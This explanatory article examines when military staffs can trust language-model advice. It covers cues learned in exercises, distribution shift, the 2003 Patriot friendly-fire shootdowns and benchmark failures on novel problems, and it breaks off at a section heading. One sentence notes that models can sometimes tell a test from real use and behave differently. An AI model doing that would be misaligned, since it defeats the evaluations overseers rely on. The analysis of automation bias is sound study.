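# When War Differs from the Exercise: Trusting Language-Model Advice Under Novelty and Deception

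## What do exercises teach staff about when to trust a language model?

A military staff is the group of officers and specialists who collect information for a commander, work out what the force could do, and turn the commander's decision into orders. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to requests in ordinary language. Staffs spend much of their day reading and writing, and use of these models grew quickly once the US military allowed them. About 80,000 Pentagon personnel used commercial AI tools in December 2025, according to the department's count (Fortune, 2026). By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon's platform for such models, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*).

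Most of those people have therefore used the tools for less than a year, and few can have used them in combat. Staffs learn to work with a model in battle largely through exercises, in which they plan and command against a simulated or acted enemy. Some staff work is rarely done anywhere else, including the joint planning process, the standard method for planning operations across the services, according to an article from Air University, the US Air Force's center for professional education.

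After a week or two of working with a model, people have a sense of which answers they can use and which they need to check. They often learn this without being taught, by noticing that certain kinds of answer keep turning out right. Whether that sense helps in a real war, against an enemy who does unscripted things and wants them to be wrong, depends on what they learned, and so on how models and exercises work.

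### What a model does with a question

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers when a prediction is wrong. They then train it further on worked examples and ratings of its answers, which makes it useful for answering questions. The model writes an answer one fragment at a time, computing how likely each possible next fragment is given all the text so far, then picking one and adding it. Current models often write out long intermediate reasoning first, which they produce in the same way. The model's information about a foreign army's tactics comes from its training text and goes no later than the date when training stopped.

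Staffs usually add documents of their own. GenAI.mil lets users upload files and offers retrieval-augmented generation, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). In this technique, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, so the answer can draw on last night's intelligence summary as well as the training text. This helps a good deal, but no step in the procedure checks the answer against what is happening on the battlefield. The documents may be wrong, or the model may misstate accurate ones. It may also hallucinate, which means producing a realistic-looking statement that has no basis in fact.

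Staffs ask language models for summaries, drafts, answers to questions about intelligence, and courses of action, which are candidate plans for who goes where, with what, and in which order. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division did a lot of drafting with AI during a rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where the Army sends brigades to fight a resident opposing force. Three captains on its staff described the work for West Point's Modern War Institute. The staff fed the division's order into a tool that listed tasks, constraints and deadlines, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. Later, the plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defense for twenty minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour after that, the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format. The brigade produced three full orders this way, in about 23 hours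 each.

At African Lion, a multinational exercise in Morocco in 2026, staff put intelligence questions in plain English to Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for targeting. Maven's interface relies on Claude, according to military and industry sources in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). An Army officer said one decision that took three minutes might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

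Opinions differ on using language models to develop courses of action. In July 2026 the Army tried out COA-GPT, which generates them, in a large experiment at Fort Irwin, which it announced in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026). The Fort Polk staff deliberately developed theirs by hand, and the captains consider that the most important finding of the rotation. An article in Military Strategy Magazine that cites experiments at the US Army War College expresses doubt that language models are currently suitable for operational and strategic planning.

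### Reliance and its cues

Reliance means acting on a model's output without independently establishing that it is right. An officer who copies a march time from a model's draft into the final order without first measuring the route is relying on the model. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This requires telling good advice from bad, because someone who trusts the model completely will accept all of its bad advice, and someone who distrusts it completely will reject all of the good.

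Nobody on a staff has time to check everything, so people sort by what they can see. A reliance cue is a feature of an answer or situation that a user treats as a sign that the model is right or wrong. Six seem likely to matter in staff work:

- Fluent doctrinal language. The draft has the format and vocabulary that a competent officer would have used. In human work this is decent evidence of competence. Model-written prose "washes away signals about who the author is," as the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani put it to Defense One (2026).
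- Stated confidence. An analyst who writes "high confidence" is reporting a judgment about the evidence. A model can produce the same phrase because assessments in its training text contain it.
- Citations, and reasons generally. A reference to a numbered report looks like work that somebody could check, and a busy reader may let the possibility of checking stand in for the check.
- Agreement between reports. The answer draws on several, and they all point the same way.
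- Agreement with the user's own view. The model's estimate matches what the intelligence officer thought at breakfast.
- Past success on similar tasks. It got the last four right.

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, warns commanders about several of these. It notes in its report on AI decision support that language models can present incorrect information confidently and make up justifications for it, and that a system's outputs can feed confirmation bias, the tendency to favor whatever supports one's existing opinion. The Fort Polk captains encountered confidently presented errors themselves and called the problem "hidden confidence", meaning output with good grammar and correct style but wrong facts.

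None of this makes the cues foolish. Every one of them can be informative, and in an exercise most of them probably are.

### How an exercise is built

Exercise designers start from what the unit has to practice and write a war around it. They usually invent the countries, armies and borders. US Army units, for example, have spent years defending a fictional country called Atropia. The designers draw up a timed list of events, and a control staff, often called the white cell, feeds these to the participants as messages, sightings and radio calls. The control staff knows the ground truth, meaning what is actually happening in the invented war. An opposing force plays the enemy, often very well, but within limits set by the training. If a brigade has come to practice crossing a river, the enemy has to let it reach the river. SoldierMod quotes a warrant officer who liked Scarlet Dragon, an Army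 event for trying out AI, because it was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables," which suggests that exercises usually have them.

Published accounts of the military's AI exercises report speed, plan quality and general trust, but not which cues participants used to decide when to trust the model. The links drawn below between how an exercise is built and the cues staff use are therefore inferences from how exercises work, though intuition gained from experience of exercises would suggest most of them.

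The reports in an exercise agree because one team writes the script. A drone sighting, an intercepted call and a prisoner's statement all point to the same battalion because the team derived all three from one line on the event list. Designers who want confusion have to add it deliberately. Participants who treat agreement as a sign of truth will mostly be right during the exercise.

Citations also do well in exercises, for a related reason. An invented country exists only in the documents its inventors wrote, so the file the software retrieves is correct more or less by definition. An invented setting also hides mistakes that come from outdated training text. A model's training text may contain years of old reporting about a real opponent, but that material is unlikely to affect its answers in an exercise set in the fictional Atropia.

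Exercises commonly limit the opposing force to a published doctrine so that units can study it beforehand. A model's assessment that sounds like the doctrine manual therefore tends to be right. The officer reading it and the people who wrote the exercise script learned from similar manuals. When the officer agrees with the model's answer, both views are quite likely to match what the control staff knows to be true, but they are hardly independent because they share a source.

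The control staff could in principle score every answer a model gives, but in practice a staff learns about the errors it has the means to find. At Fort Polk the section chiefs caught wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), control measures that did not exist in the original order, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains point out that any one of these errors could have led to troops firing on their own side. Someone can find all of them by checking the order and a map. The list includes no misjudgments of what the enemy intended. No document in the headquarters could have exposed one, and the staff had kept the tools away from much of that work anyway. The rotation is therefore good evidence that disciplined people catch clerical errors, but very little evidence about whether they would catch other kinds.

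Prepared data makes the last cue, past success, easier to achieve in an exercise. If a tool has been used only on such data, its record partly reflects the work of the people who prepared it. Outside exercises, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found in *Beyond Targeting* that much of the data planning software would need is held by individual units in slides and home-made spreadsheets, and that the Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

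### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of short experiments in which companies build planning software alongside the operators who try it. In the third, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and a set of AI tools worked on problems such as planning a strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

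The 97% figure is for the winning tool, and Henley gives no figure for the others. The 48% figure is for typical human performance. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the program, qualified the comparison further in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The winning company had normalized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages of a briefing package of about 20 pages. The people got the same package and had one hour, under deliberate stress, to work on problems outside their normal training. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

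War on the Rocks explains "viable" as meaning that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the composition of the force. A plan can satisfy those constraints and still send aircraft into an ambush. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the program's framework, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force does not say which tools contained a language model, so DASH is evidence about AI planning software in general and only indirectly about the chatbots staff officers use.

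Participants could reasonably conclude that such software, given a clean brief, can produce plans that respect fuel and timing limits much faster than a crew under pressure, and that at least one product does so more reliably than the crew did. They would also have seen that the crew was less reliable because people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing when time ran short, which the best tools did not do. The exercise would not justify concluding that the other tools were as good, that the best product would cope with raw data, or that an experienced staff would fail half the time on a familiar problem.

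The 97% in DASH 3 is weak evidence of how well the software accounts for weather, a source of error in the previous round. In DASH 2 the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human crew produced three in 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target under cloud. An official account at Air University reports that the software was as accurate as humans and that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. DASH 3 mostly left out weather because the simulation could not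 fully include it, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

Having many solutions to choose from also pushes people to rely on cues. Two of the DASH 2 companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody reads 300 plans, so operators look at the top of the ranking and the reasons beside it, which the tools supplied in most cases (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*).

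Trust rose as DASH 3 went on. Lt. Ashley Nguyen arrived skeptical, found that some outputs were "about 80% solutions," and came to trust the system more as a source of starting points, which is a sensible way to use a draft. But appropriate reliance requires accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, and Henley's article doesn't report how often operators did so. Experience alone may not teach them to tell good plans from bad. If 97 plans in 100 are sound and errors fall at random, someone who examines 20 plans has about a 54% chance of never seeing a bad one.

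The Air Force has since made its scenarios harder. According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, veteran operators wrote the problems for a later sprint, and the rules of engagement changed partway through. Ohlund wants to move beyond "simple, reactive scenarios." These changes make an exercise feel more like war, but the article does not address whether they make a model's good and bad answers look as they would in war.

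### Distribution shift

CSET's report warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The technical term is distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. Conditions similar to those of training and testing are called "in-distribution."

A shift can take two forms, which call for different kinds of alertness. In one, the inputs are unfamiliar, such as a drone of a type that appears in no document or a report in a format the software has never processed. In the other, the inputs look ordinary but the right answer to them has changed. For example, if bridging equipment near a river has always meant a crossing and the enemy starts parking it there to deceive, the report will read as before but the old conclusion will be wrong.

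Claude's infrared example roughly illustrates the second form. The target and the weapon were the same as on a clear day, but cloud made the pairing wrong. The match is only rough because Claude blamed factors that the developers had not had time to build in, and nobody reported what weather their test data contained. In principle, new documents can help with either form, since a description of the drone or a warning about the parked bridges can be given to the model with the question. But somebody must first work out that the meaning of the bridges has changed, and nothing in the report itself prompts anyone to check.

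A staff officer's sense of when to trust the model also comes from a limited set of cases, mostly exercises, and it can go wrong in the same two ways. An answer may be unlike any the officer has seen before, or it may be wrong even though it looks just like answers that were always right.

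## Why can a cue that worked in an exercise mislead in war?

An officer may correctly conclude from an exercise that a model's confident, well-cited answers are usually right. That conclusion can be false in a war, even if the model is the same and its answers look the same. A short calculation shows how, and something similar happened to trained crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system in 2003.

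### Cue validity

Cue validity is the probability that the model is right given that the cue is present, in a stated set of conditions. It depends on how often the model is right overall, how often the cue appears with its right answers, and how often the cue appears with its wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

P(right | cue) = P(right) × P(cue | right) ÷ [P(right) × P(cue | right) + P(wrong) × P(cue | wrong)]

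The vertical bar means "given." The part before the division sign is the share of all answers that are right and carry the cue. The part in brackets is the share of all answers that carry the cue, right or wrong.

A user in an exercise learns from experience roughly what to expect for the left-hand side of this formula, without learning the quantities on the right. That works well enough until one of those quantities changes, because the left-hand side then changes too and the user's expectation is out of date.

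The likelihood ratio compares the cue's two frequencies. It is P(cue | right) divided by P(cue | wrong), so a ratio of 4 means the cue is four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. Multiplying the odds that the model is right before the user sees the cue by this ratio gives the odds afterward. A cue that appears on every answer has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds, however reassuring it looks. Fluent doctrinal language may already have a ratio close to 1.

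### One cue in four sets of conditions

One example of a cue is a confident answer that cites two agreeing reports. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

In the exercise, the model is right 90 times in 100. The cue appears with 72 of the 90 right answers (80%) and 2 of the 10 wrong ones (20%). Of the 74 answers with the cue, 72 are right, so the cue's validity is 97%. If a staff acts on those 74 answers and checks the other 26, only 2 wrong answers go unchecked.

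If the war only brings harder questions, the model's accuracy might fall to 60% while the cue separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. The cue's validity would still fall to 86%, because there would be more wrong answers and a fifth of them would carry the cue.

Novelty can also weaken the cue. If the enemy fields a new kind of drone, two observers may both report it as the old kind, and the model will cite two agreeing reports for a wrong answer. If accuracy is again 60%, and the cue appears with 80% of right answers but now with 60% of wrong ones, its validity is 67%.

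An adversary who knows what a staff finds convincing can try to supply it as part of a deception. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the cue appears with 70% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The cue's validity, meaning the share of answers with the cue that are right, is then 25%, which is lower than the model's overall accuracy.

| Conditions (invented) | Right answers in 100 | Right, with cue | Wrong, with cue | Likelihood ratio | Right when cue is present | Right when cue is absent |
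|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 90 | 72 | 2 | 4 | 97% | 69% |
| Lower accuracy only | 60 | 48 | 8 | 4 | 86% | 27% |
| Novelty | 60 | 48 | 24 | 1.3 | 67% | 43% |
| Deception | 30 | 21 | 63 | 0.8 | 25% | 56% |

Under deception the likelihood ratio is below 1, so the cue is more common among wrong answers than right ones, and seeing it should make an officer trust the answer less. Answers without the cue are right 56% of the time, more than twice as often as those with it. A staff that still follows its old rule will therefore act on the less accurate answers and check the more accurate ones. Low accuracy accounts for only part of the damage. Even with accuracy down to 30%, the cue's validity would have been 63% if it had kept its likelihood ratio of 4 from the exercise.

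In principle, a staff that knew the ratio had fallen below 1 could reverse the rule and treat the cue as a warning. But the staff would have to know which conditions it was in, and the cue's frequency is little help in working that out. The cue appears on 74 of every 100 answers in the exercise and on 72 under novelty, a difference too small to notice. Under deception it appears on 84, so the model seems to be performing unusually well.

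An average over a whole campaign can also hide the problem. If a fifth of the answers came from the deception conditions and the rest from conditions like the exercise, the cue's overall validity would be about 81%, which most people would consider useful. But the cue would be right only a quarter of the time on the subjects the enemy had chosen to lie about.

### Why staff may not find out

The cue would not mislead a staff for long if somebody checked the model's answers every evening. Under the novelty figures, a third of the answers with the cue are wrong, so the chance of ten in a row being right is less than 2%. But a staff that learns the truth about only one in twenty of these answers has to go through 200 of them to get ten results.

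In an exercise, the control staff can tell participants the truth that evening or at the final review, but in war the truth may come late. In December 2026, MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026) reported an Army finding, from an unnamed official, about a strike roughly nine months earlier. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Navy released its investigation almost a year later, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The public found out on these dates, and the units involved surely learned much sooner. Early accounts can also conflict. After a friendly-fire incident over Kuwait in March 2026, most accounts attributed it to a Kuwaiti Patriot missile, while anonymous officials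 blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

These are also the easy cases, because a shot-down aircraft leaves wreckage and a board of officers has the job of explaining it. Much of what a staff asks a language model leaves no such evidence and gets no such investigation. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) distinguishes labels from plans and forecasts. If a program labels an object as an enemy vehicle, somebody can in principle go and look. But the truth of a plan, or of a forecast of what the enemy intends, "may remain contestable even after the fact," because a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on bad reasoning. The article presents an argument rather than an experiment, but this part of it seems hard to dispute.

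Acting on a model's answer can also destroy the evidence of whether it was right. Suppose the model predicts an attack in the north, the commander moves the reserve north, and no attack comes. The model may have been wrong, or the enemy may have seen the reserve arrive and changed plans. An officer who already trusts the model will probably prefer the second explanation, and may never be able to rule it out.

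War does give some feedback quickly. A column that finds a bridge missing reports it within minutes. But such feedback mostly concerns routes, distances and unit names, which the section chiefs at Fort Polk could check anyway. If a model keeps getting those right, officers may also come to trust its estimates of the enemy, even though they have learned almost nothing about how accurate those estimates are. A later section takes up the experimental question of whether people notice a change when they get so little feedback.

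### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them. MIT Technology Review explains that the crew see these classifications as icons on a screen. The icon was the crew's reliance cue. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

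John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in cluttered air where targets are easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot, the guidance was to leave the automatic mode off.

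The Army became confident in Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraq's Scud missiles, although outside scientists disputed the results. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Over the next 12 years, the officers who controlled Patriot's fire trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky "atrophied," the word used in an Army briefing that Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes.

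Iraq, however, fired no Scuds at Patriot units, according to *Patriots hold your applause* (2003). It used slower missiles that were easier to hit, along with low-flying cruise missiles that Patriot failed to stop. In 30 days, nine ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense. Crews had prepared for large numbers of missiles but mostly encountered friendly aircraft, and false alarms became the main danger, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

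This is close to the "lower accuracy only" row of the table. A missile icon is nearly always right when most of the fast objects in the air are missiles, but the same software with the same error rate produces far more false icons for each true one when almost all of those objects are friendly. US Patriot units made 11 engagements. Nine were against missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The comparison is rough, since one sortie could pass many batteries and be classified many times, but it shows how an error rate that would look excellent in a test can still produce an intolerable share of wrong shots.

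Patriot's software used flight behavior to help identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Its programmers had set very broad criteria, based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land in Kuwait. The Patriot crew saw an icon for a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It got no reply, and they fired. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF inquiry, which considered that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew had trained on generic threats, without a focus on Iraq's weapons or on recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified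 the aircraft as its path changed. According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, but according to Hawley's 2007 report, they had less than ten seconds.

Misplaced trust was only one cause. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF used by all coalition aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. US Central Command concluded that the battery crew had fired in perceived self-defense and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

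Commanders had already tried to correct the problem before the F/A-18 was lost. They had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so they could check again before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready," intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. The Air Force then took away Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, which Hawley says effectively took it out of the fight. Within one short campaign, the coalition had gone from accepting almost everything the system reported to accepting almost nothing, and neither is appropriate reliance. The report on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to reach the public (Ricks,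 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, judging eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. On the shootdowns, it found that the system's procedures, displays and software poorly matched conditions in Iraq. Operators had learned to trust software that ran largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack. The board recommended giving operators more control and, in a passage that Hawley quotes, training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises."

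Hawley was harder on the Army. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question, along with training that an Army inquiry had criticized as "rote drills." Crews believed they were ready for combat because they were good at the routines. In his 2017 paper, he argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that trust in such a system has to be specific to the situation. He had warned about much of this in a 1992 paper.

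The exercise in the worked example gives no sign that anything is wrong, but the Army's tests of Patriot did. Several had shown the software misclassifying tracks, and the Defense Science Board noted that many training exercises had revealed poor IFF performance. Operator training never covered the misclassification, so crews went on believing that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Better exercises would not have been enough in 2003 unless somebody had also passed on what the existing ones had revealed.

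An earlier Patriot failure came from a different mismatch. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software grew during long continuous operation. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that specialists had written a fix but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. The article also cites Rebecca Slayton's research showing that missile defense systems need very different software settings in field tests and in real use.

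After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when operators faced unexpected situations they had not trained for.

### How far this applies to language models

The organizational lesson from Patriot applies most easily to language models. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses its Aegis combat system, and concludes that training, doctrine and certification can build in automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. An army could build in the same bias toward a chatbot by rewarding staffs for speed in exercises where the chatbot's answers are nearly always right.

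Patriot and a language model are less alike as technologies. Patriot sorted radar tracks into a few categories using criteria that people had programmed, so the RAF inquiry could examine the criteria and say that they were too broad. A language model answers open questions in prose and has no comparable list of rules for an inquiry to read. Patriot's subject matter was also simpler, because a missile has to obey the laws of motion, while an enemy commander can change his mind. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behavior, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking.

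A planning staff has more chances to stop a mistake than a Patriot crew did. The crew had a minute at most, and in automatic mode the system could fire without them. A staff usually has hours, and a person has to turn the model's draft into an order. Hawley's findings about vigilance concern people watching a screen on which nothing happens for hours, so they probably apply less to officers who are busy editing. But unlike an icon on a screen, a wrong answer from a language model can come with reasons and citations, and in war it may be months before anyone can show that it was wrong, if anyone ever can.

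Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, so a model's good behavior in an exercise may not carry over to war.

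## How do a model's errors change when the enemy does something new?

A language model will often describe an unfamiliar tactic as the familiar one it most resembles. The answer reads well, its parts agree with each other, and every unit name and grid reference in it may be correct, but it misstates what the enemy is doing. The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught errors by comparing a draft with the order and a map, which would not reveal this one.

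### A year of drones in Ukraine

For the first two years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, operators steered most small attack drones by radio. Both armies learned to listen for the signals and jam them, and silence on the control frequencies became fairly good evidence that no attack drone was near.

In March 2024, Ukrainian specialists examined a captured Russian drone that trailed a thin optical fiber back to its operator. It used no radio link, so radio detectors and jammers did not work against it. According to press accounts, Russian units flew such drones from August 2024 in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukrainian troops had just entered. By early 2025, Russian crews were using them to hunt trucks on the main road that supplied those troops. The drones were one of several causes of the Ukrainian withdrawal that March from Sudzha, the main town they held there. By then Ukraine was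 building its own fiber-optic drones, and both sides began hanging nets over roads.

About a year passed between the first captured example and the loss of Sudzha. An account of Russian attack drones written in February 2024 would have been accurate at the time, but a staff that used it to plan a convoy a year later could have lost the convoy.

### How a model arrives at the old reading

Suppose a staff in early 2025 asks a model whether a road is safe for a supply column. The model's training text ended before the enemy changed its methods. The staff gives it three reports: the electronic warfare team has heard no drone signals since midnight, the jammers are working, and two trucks burned on the road at dawn.

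In nearly all of the model's training text, silence on the control frequencies goes with a low drone threat, so the model writes that the threat is low. It then generates the rest of its answer from text that includes that sentence. Mines and artillery are the explanations for the burned trucks that fit a low drone threat, so the model recommends sweeping the verges and spacing the vehicles further apart. Each sentence makes the next one more likely, and the finished answer is more consistent than the evidence.

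A model that reasons at length before answering may flag the trucks as odd and list other explanations, and a user can prompt it to do so. But it still tends to favor the pattern that is most common in its training text.

Models make the same error in computer network defense. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists it among the ways models fail when they help analysts describe attacks. When an attacker does something absent from earlier data, such as abusing a cloud service's interface, the model falls back on an outdated template and describes a traditional break-in to a server.

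A tactic can be new only in how it combines known techniques. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), a theoretical paper that also draws its example from cyber attacks, describes an adversary who combines them in a way no known attacker has. Every item in the defender's report matches a catalog entry, so the report scores low on measures of unusual wording. Armies often use new combinations of old equipment because they are cheaper and quicker than developing new equipment. Such combinations are hard for a language model because each familiar term in the report leads it toward the usual account of that term.

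A careful clerk can find an invented citation or a misread order by comparing one text with another. In the convoy example, the reports are true, the citations are real, and the answer agrees with the reports, so the same check would not show that the answer is wrong about what is waiting beside the road.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, which may be many months in the past when a staff first uses the model. Developers need time to finish and test the model, and approving it for a military network may take even longer.

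The period just before the cutoff is also thinly covered. People go on writing about an event for years, so the training text of a model trained shortly afterward includes only the first few accounts. If that text ended in April 2024, it might contain a handful of mentions of fiber-optic drones and a vast amount about jamming the radio-controlled kind. Models trained since then will have plenty of text about fiber-optic drones, but none about what the enemy started doing after their own cutoff. For most conflicts, there was little public text to begin with. CSET lists the scarcity of combat data among the limits on what AI can predict in war.

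Giving the model current documents can fix much of this. The clearest measurement is *DiG-bench* (2026), although it covers only games. It has 70 games whose rules the player has to discover. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of them unaided. When the researchers gave it a short description of each game's rules, with no advice on strategy, it beat 69, so it could nearly always work out what to do once it knew the rules.

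This is encouraging for intelligence officers, because two sentences in the prompt saying that the enemy now flies drones that emit no radio signal would probably have corrected the model's answer about the convoy.

But the rules in *DiG-bench* were complete and correct, written by the people who built the games. The first description of a new weapon is more likely to be a photograph of a wreck and a guess, and the first units to meet a new tactic are often unable to write anything. If someone does write a note, the search software still has to find it. A question about the drone threat will match the one new document but also hundreds of older ones about jamming, because all of them are about drones. And a model that receives the correction may still not use it. The catalog of cyber failures has a category for answers that repeat one company's outdated claim and ignore later corrections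 from others.

### Experiments that change a familiar problem

The most direct way to measure this kind of error is to take problems a model can solve, change something that matters, and count how many it still solves.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was correct in 68 of the changed questions. Six models then answered both the original and changed versions of those 68.

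All six models did worse on the changed form. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 from 81% to 43%. The other three, versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, lost 26 to 37 percentage points.

When a model got a changed question wrong, it had nearly always chosen a familiar diagnosis or treatment that did not fit the patient, when the right answer was that none of the listed options fit. An intelligence officer faces the same choice when the enemy does something that is not on the list of enemy courses of action taken from doctrine.

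There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers, though. Only the list of answers changed, while the patients and their illnesses stayed the same. "None of the other answers" is an odd option that a test-taker might avoid out of habit, and the researchers did not give the questions to doctors, so nobody knows how much doctors' scores would have dropped. The sample is also small. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the two whose scores fell least were the two built to reason at length, as most leading models now are. The larger drops therefore probably overstate how much a current model's score would fall on the same questions.

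A model's results can also depend on the software around it. Researchers working with Duke University gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a hand-made harness, the program that passes a game to the model and returns its moves. The Decoder reports that the model with this harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they did not. The skill on the first game came largely from the people who wrote the harness. In an exercise, a staff would have trouble telling such people's skill from the model's, especially if a company's engineers had prepared the software for the scenario, as happened with the data in DASH 3.

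### What a model does when it misreads a new world

The games in that comparison come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small environments built by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general intelligence in AI. The foundation designed them so that no player could have seen them before. The player gets no instructions and has to try actions, see what changes, guess the goal and then reach it. People with no special training have solved every environment.

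The test records the model's reasoning alongside each move, so a reader can see how an error forms. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of these records from two models that both scored under 1%. The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met a puzzle about combining keys and decided that it resembled Breakout, an arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. "The central object might be the ball," it wrote, in a passage that The Decoder quotes. The model built a theory of the whole game from a slight visual resemblance and spent its moves testing the wrong things.

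Success could make matters worse. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for the plan to work anyway. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus held to its theory more firmly and never recovered. An exercise can resemble that first level. If the opposing force has to let a brigade reach the river, a plan built on a misreading of the enemy may still get the brigade there, and the result will be recorded as a success for both the staff and its tool.

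The two models also failed differently. Opus tended to settle on one wrong theory and act on it vigorously. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea, then moved through several others without committing to any. The second failure is much safer for a staff, because an answer that keeps shifting between theories gives them an obvious reason to check it.

### The scores since March

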